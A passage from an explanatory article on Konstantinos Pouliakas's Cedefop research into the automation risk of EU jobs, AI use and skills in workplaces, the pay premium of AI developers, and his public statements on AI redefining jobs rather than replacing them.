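The first ESJS collected data on skills, routine tasks and whether workplaces had adopted new technology, so Pouliakas already had data he could use to study automation. About 43% of employees reported that their workplace had introduced new machines or computer systems in the previous five years.

In 2018 Pouliakas used the survey to test the best-known estimate of automation risk (the probability that machines or software could do a job). Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford had estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. Pouliakas described a debate split between "doom and gloom" and "boon" scenarios, but gave no personal reason for taking up the subject. He probably did so because he had suitable data and his employer, Cedefop, wanted the question answered. Cedefop was starting a programme on digitalisation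 and the future of work at about the same time.

### The 2018 automation study

Frey and Osborne had asked experts in machine learning to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They related these judgments to nine measures of things that machines did badly, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and then predicted the risk of automation for 702 occupations.

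Their method gives everyone in an occupation the same risk, even though two accountants may do quite different tasks. Other economists had already used the OECD's survey to look at individual workers' tasks, and they estimated that only 9% to 14% of jobs were at high risk. Pouliakas took the same approach with the ESJS, which had more information on the skills that jobs need.

He kept the experts' labels for 70 occupations, so he first had to find people in those occupations. Using a simple form of text mining, he searched for keywords in the job descriptions of about 14,097 respondents, which linguists had translated into English. For cashiers, the keywords included "checkout assistant" and "cash register". He made the rules strict, so "chief" alone did not count as a chief executive because it would also have picked up police chiefs. The search produced 3,471 matches in 68 of the 70 occupations,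 and 55% of the matched workers were in occupations that the experts had labelled automatable.

Pouliakas then fitted a model to these workers to see which skills and tasks went with the label:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂C))

P is the probability that a job belongs to the automatable group, s stands for the job's skills and tasks, and C stands for the worker's country. The β terms are weights that the model estimates from the data. The sum in the inner brackets is a score. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%.

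Jobs were more likely to be automatable if they involved routine tasks, advanced numeracy or specialised technical skills, and less likely if they involved autonomy, planning, teamwork or dealing with customers. Unexpectedly, jobs that required more learning were also more likely to be automatable. Pouliakas suggested that people in such jobs may have to keep learning because the technology around them keeps changing.

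Finally, he applied the weights to the rest of the sample. The median employee had a 51% probability of being in an automatable job. The labels in the table come from Cedefop's article about the study.

| Probability of automation | Cedefop's label | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | High risk | 14% |
| 50–70% | Transformation | 40% |
| 30–50% | Some adjustment | 34% |
| Under 30% | Little change | 12% |

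A worker in the top group has a job that closely resembles those the experts called automatable. This does not mean that a machine could do 70% of the tasks, or that the worker has a 70% chance of losing the job. Cedefop's labels blur the distinction because they describe how much a job will change, whereas the model estimated the probability that the whole job is automatable.

The 14% is about 31 million workers. Cedefop also gave a lower figure of 8%, or about 18 million, which left out workers whose employers paid for their training, on the reasoning that these employers were helping staff adapt. But an employer can train people and still replace some of them later, so the lower figure depends on an assumption about employers' intentions.

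High-risk jobs were more common among men, people with less education and people who had previously been unemployed. Pouliakas also compared pay and job satisfaction, which he had studied at Aberdeen. Workers in high-risk jobs earned about 3.5% less an hour than comparable workers, were less satisfied and were more afraid of losing their jobs.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

The result is sensitive to the model's details. When Pouliakas entered the skills separately instead of combining some of them, the share at very high risk rose from 14% to about 20%. This is still well below Frey and Osborne's 47%, but it does not directly refute their estimate, because Pouliakas studied a different labour market and accepted their experts' labels. He tested how far those labels extend to individual jobs, not whether the experts were right.

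The ESJS was also an imperfect substitute for the original measures. It had no question about working in cramped or awkward positions, which Frey and Osborne had treated as an obstacle to automation. Its nearest measure of care work was the importance of "customer-handling" skills, which did not distinguish looking after people from selling to them.

The workers whose job descriptions were used to train the model were not typical either. Online respondents described their jobs only if they could not find their occupation in a list, and those who gave descriptions were older, less educated and more often female than the full sample. Pouliakas acknowledged this problem and also called it a "generous assumption" that the same relationship between skills and automation holds in every EU country.

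Pouliakas later made broader criticisms of this kind of research, including his own study, in *Artificial intelligence and job automation* (2021). He argued that such studies extend a few experts' subjective opinions about a small set of occupations to the entire workforce. He also argued that they treat jobs as fixed bundles of tasks, although employers often change what a job involves when they automate part of it.

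A more serious problem is that the experts were judging the technology of 2013. As Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire pointed out in *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (2025), generative AI can also do complex work with language, sound and images, which widens the range of jobs it may affect. The 14% estimate is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### "Technological alarmism" and the move to AI

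In 2017, 72% of EU citizens feared that technology would take people's jobs, according to a survey cited by Cedefop. Pouliakas examined such fears with Seamus McGuinness and Paul Redmond in a paper on "technological alarmism", circulated in 2019 and published in a journal in 2023.

Automation takes tasks away from workers, which economists call displacement, but it can also create new tasks for them, which they call reinstatement. Estimates of automation risk cover only displacement. In 2021 Pouliakas wrote that analyses of the ESJS had shown alarm was unwarranted, because new technology usually goes together with more varied work and with workers improving their skills.

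The ESJS provides better evidence about jobs that survive than about jobs that disappear, because it leaves out unemployed people and so misses anyone who lost a job to a machine and did not find another. Workers who kept their jobs may also have been the ones most able to learn new skills.

In the 2021 paper, Pouliakas also began to distinguish AI from other automation. He used Skills OVATE, Cedefop's database of online job advertisements, to find which activities employers wanted in occupations exposed to different technologies. Occupations exposed to robots involved physical work and inspecting equipment, while those exposed to AI were more likely to involve thinking creatively or judging whether something met a standard. He concluded that it is a mistake to associate AI only with job losses, since it may also make skilled workers more productive.

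An occupation's exposure to AI does not show whether AI will help or replace its workers. Job advertisements are an incomplete record of work because they list what employers ask for but not whom they hire. The paper's best model correctly identified whether an occupation was automatable about seven times in ten, and it did better with descriptions from experts or workers than with advertisements.

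### The AI skills survey

None of this research measured how many people were using AI at work. Cedefop designed its AI skills survey to do this in December 2023, as a follow-up to the second ESJS. Employees aged 16 to 64 answered it online between 21 February and 8 May 2024, according to Cedefop's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Workplaces* (2024). They lived in Belgium, Czechia, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain.

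Verian drew the respondents from panels it recruited by random sampling, a better basis for estimates than the quotas in the first ESJS. The target was 500 people per country, except in Luxembourg, where 250 took part. Differences of a few percentage points between countries may therefore be due to chance.

| Finding | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Feared losing their job completely because of AI | 15% | All workers |
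| Believed AI could do more than half of their tasks | 20% | All workers |
| Thought they would probably need new knowledge and skills because of AI within five years | 61% | All workers |
| Had trained in using AI in the previous year | 15% | All workers |
| Did tasks faster because of AI | 68% | Workers using AI |
| Had some new tasks because of AI | 41% | Workers using AI |
| No longer did some tasks because of AI | 30% | Workers using AI |

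The answers about tasks suggest that AI was changing jobs in both directions, but they do not show how large the changes were. Losing one minor task and losing half a job would both count as "some tasks". The 20% figure also reflects what people believed, and many of them may never have tried to do their work with AI.

Cedefop has published several figures for AI use from this survey. According to the most precise, 28% of workers said that they or their co-workers used AI at their workplace, 55% said no and 16% were unsure. Pouliakas and Becuwe also report in slides that 64% used AI to do their own jobs, apparently meaning 64% of those who had said yes. If so, only about 18% of all workers were using it themselves.

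The summary of Cedefop's *Skills empower workers in the AI revolution* (2025) describes "more than a quarter" of workers as experimenting with AI, which fits the 28% but makes it sound like personal use. Cedefop's account of a talk Pouliakas gave in 2025 puts the figure at "around 1 in 3". This is probably loose rounding. Excluding people who were unsure would also give about a third (28 out of 83, or 34%), but Cedefop does not mention such a calculation. Either way, the higher figure is not evidence that AI use grew after 2024.

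More than a third of workers in Luxembourg, Belgium, Germany and France reported AI use at their workplace, compared with 24% in Poland, 21% in Greece and 16% in Spain. Women and older workers were less likely to use AI.

Cedefop has since begun to study how AI may change car manufacturing, the nursing of older people and the creative industries. It says researchers are using interviews, workshops and repeated rounds of questionnaires to develop scenarios for each industry, and it plans to publish the results in 2026 and 2027. Pouliakas also contributed to an August 2026 report on AI and the demand for skills, which the European Training Foundation (ETF, 2026) prepared with Cedefop, the ILO and other organisations.

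### The pay of AI developers

Far fewer people build AI systems than use them. To study the builders' pay, Pouliakas and colleagues went back to the second ESJS, from 2021, in which people who wrote computer programs reported whether they used AI methods such as machine learning. The data predate ChatGPT, and using a chatbot would not have counted.

Among workers with at least upper secondary education, AI developers earned about 11% to 21% more an hour than people who did not program. Comparing them with other programmers is more informative because it removes the extra pay for coding in general. The premium over other programmers was 7% to 8% after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, and 4% to 6% after they also adjusted for the job and its skill demands.

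The researchers preferred estimates with fewer controls because knowing how to build AI may help someone get a more demanding job, and comparing only people in similar jobs would leave out that part of the reward. But these estimates may also include the effect of general ability, which the survey did not measure.

The premium over other programmers was about 11% for women and 4% for men. The researchers attributed the difference to the scarcity of women with AI skills, but did not test this explanation.

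They also found that performance-related pay, a subject of Pouliakas's earliest research, was more common among AI developers. About 72% of them received some, compared with 46% of other programmers and 26% of non-programmers. Such pay accounted for roughly 15% of the developers' higher wages. This helps explain the "gamble" in the title, since developers' pay varied widely and depended more on results.

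The researchers then used wage decomposition to compare AI developers with other workers who had at least upper secondary education. The pay gap was 0.23 log points, or about 26%, and much of it remained unexplained. The unexplained part may include a reward for AI skills, but also anything else the survey did not measure.

More fundamentally, the survey may not have identified AI developers correctly. They made up 7.9% of workers with at least upper secondary education, and about half of all programmers. Among people interviewed by telephone, the share was only 1.5%. An earlier study with a narrower definition put the AI workforce at 0.34% of employment in OECD countries.

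Pouliakas and colleagues treated 7.9% as an upper limit and suggested that programmers were more willing to answer online. They had already excluded 401 less-educated respondents who said they programmed with AI, partly because many worked in sales or manual jobs and may have misunderstood the question. Some of the remaining respondents may have misunderstood it too, which could also help explain why those counted as developers were concentrated at both very high and very low wages.

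### Public statements on AI

Pouliakas's public statements about AI concern jobs, skills and training. He has no known position on AI catastrophe or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

His most general claim is that AI is "more about redefining jobs rather than replacing them". Pouliakas made it on 3 April 2025, in an online discussion with an official from the European Commission's AI Office (Santini, 2025, *Digital Skills Talks 11th episode "From policy to practice"*). He was describing the 2024 survey, in which more AI users had gained tasks than had lost them. The statement appears in Milikic's *AI literacy at work*, an article on an EU website marked as updated in February 2026.

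Later research partly supports him. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) wrote in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that overall employment data showed little immediate displacement. But the evidence on young workers is less reassuring, and participants in a Brussels workshop chose vacancies for junior staff as one of four signals the EU should watch.

In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in the total number of workers.

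Neither result proves that AI was the cause, but together they show a gap in Pouliakas's evidence. If firms keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners, a survey of employees will find many changed jobs and few lost ones, and it will miss the young people who were never hired. His claim is therefore more convincing for people already in work than for those trying to start a career. Pouliakas has no known reply to either study.

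In June 2026, after a seminar in Brussels on skills and competitiveness, he discussed workers' readiness for AI. He said that 42% of European workers, and 51% in Greece, needed more AI skills, and that 40% to 60% of Europeans in work had low AI literacy, Καρδαμπίκης reported. AI literacy means being able to use AI tools, judge their output and understand their limits. In the 2024 survey, only 6% of Greeks said they knew "very well" how to interpret AI results and understand their limitations, and another 29% said "fairly well".

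The 42% and 51% are probably also from 2024, since both appear in a chart of AI skill gaps in slides Pouliakas presented that June. They are workers' own assessments, and they may be out of date because AI has changed quickly in the two years since. Some workers may have learned to use the tools, and others may have discovered how much they still do not know.

In November 2026 Pouliakas distinguished between faster work and good work, which fits the results of the 2024 survey. Most AI users did tasks faster, but Pouliakas and Becuwe reported that for 55% of workers AI had not improved how they did their jobs. At the November conference Pouliakas also described a large gap in skills and in the use of AI tools in Greece and the rest of Europe, according to emakedonia.gr.
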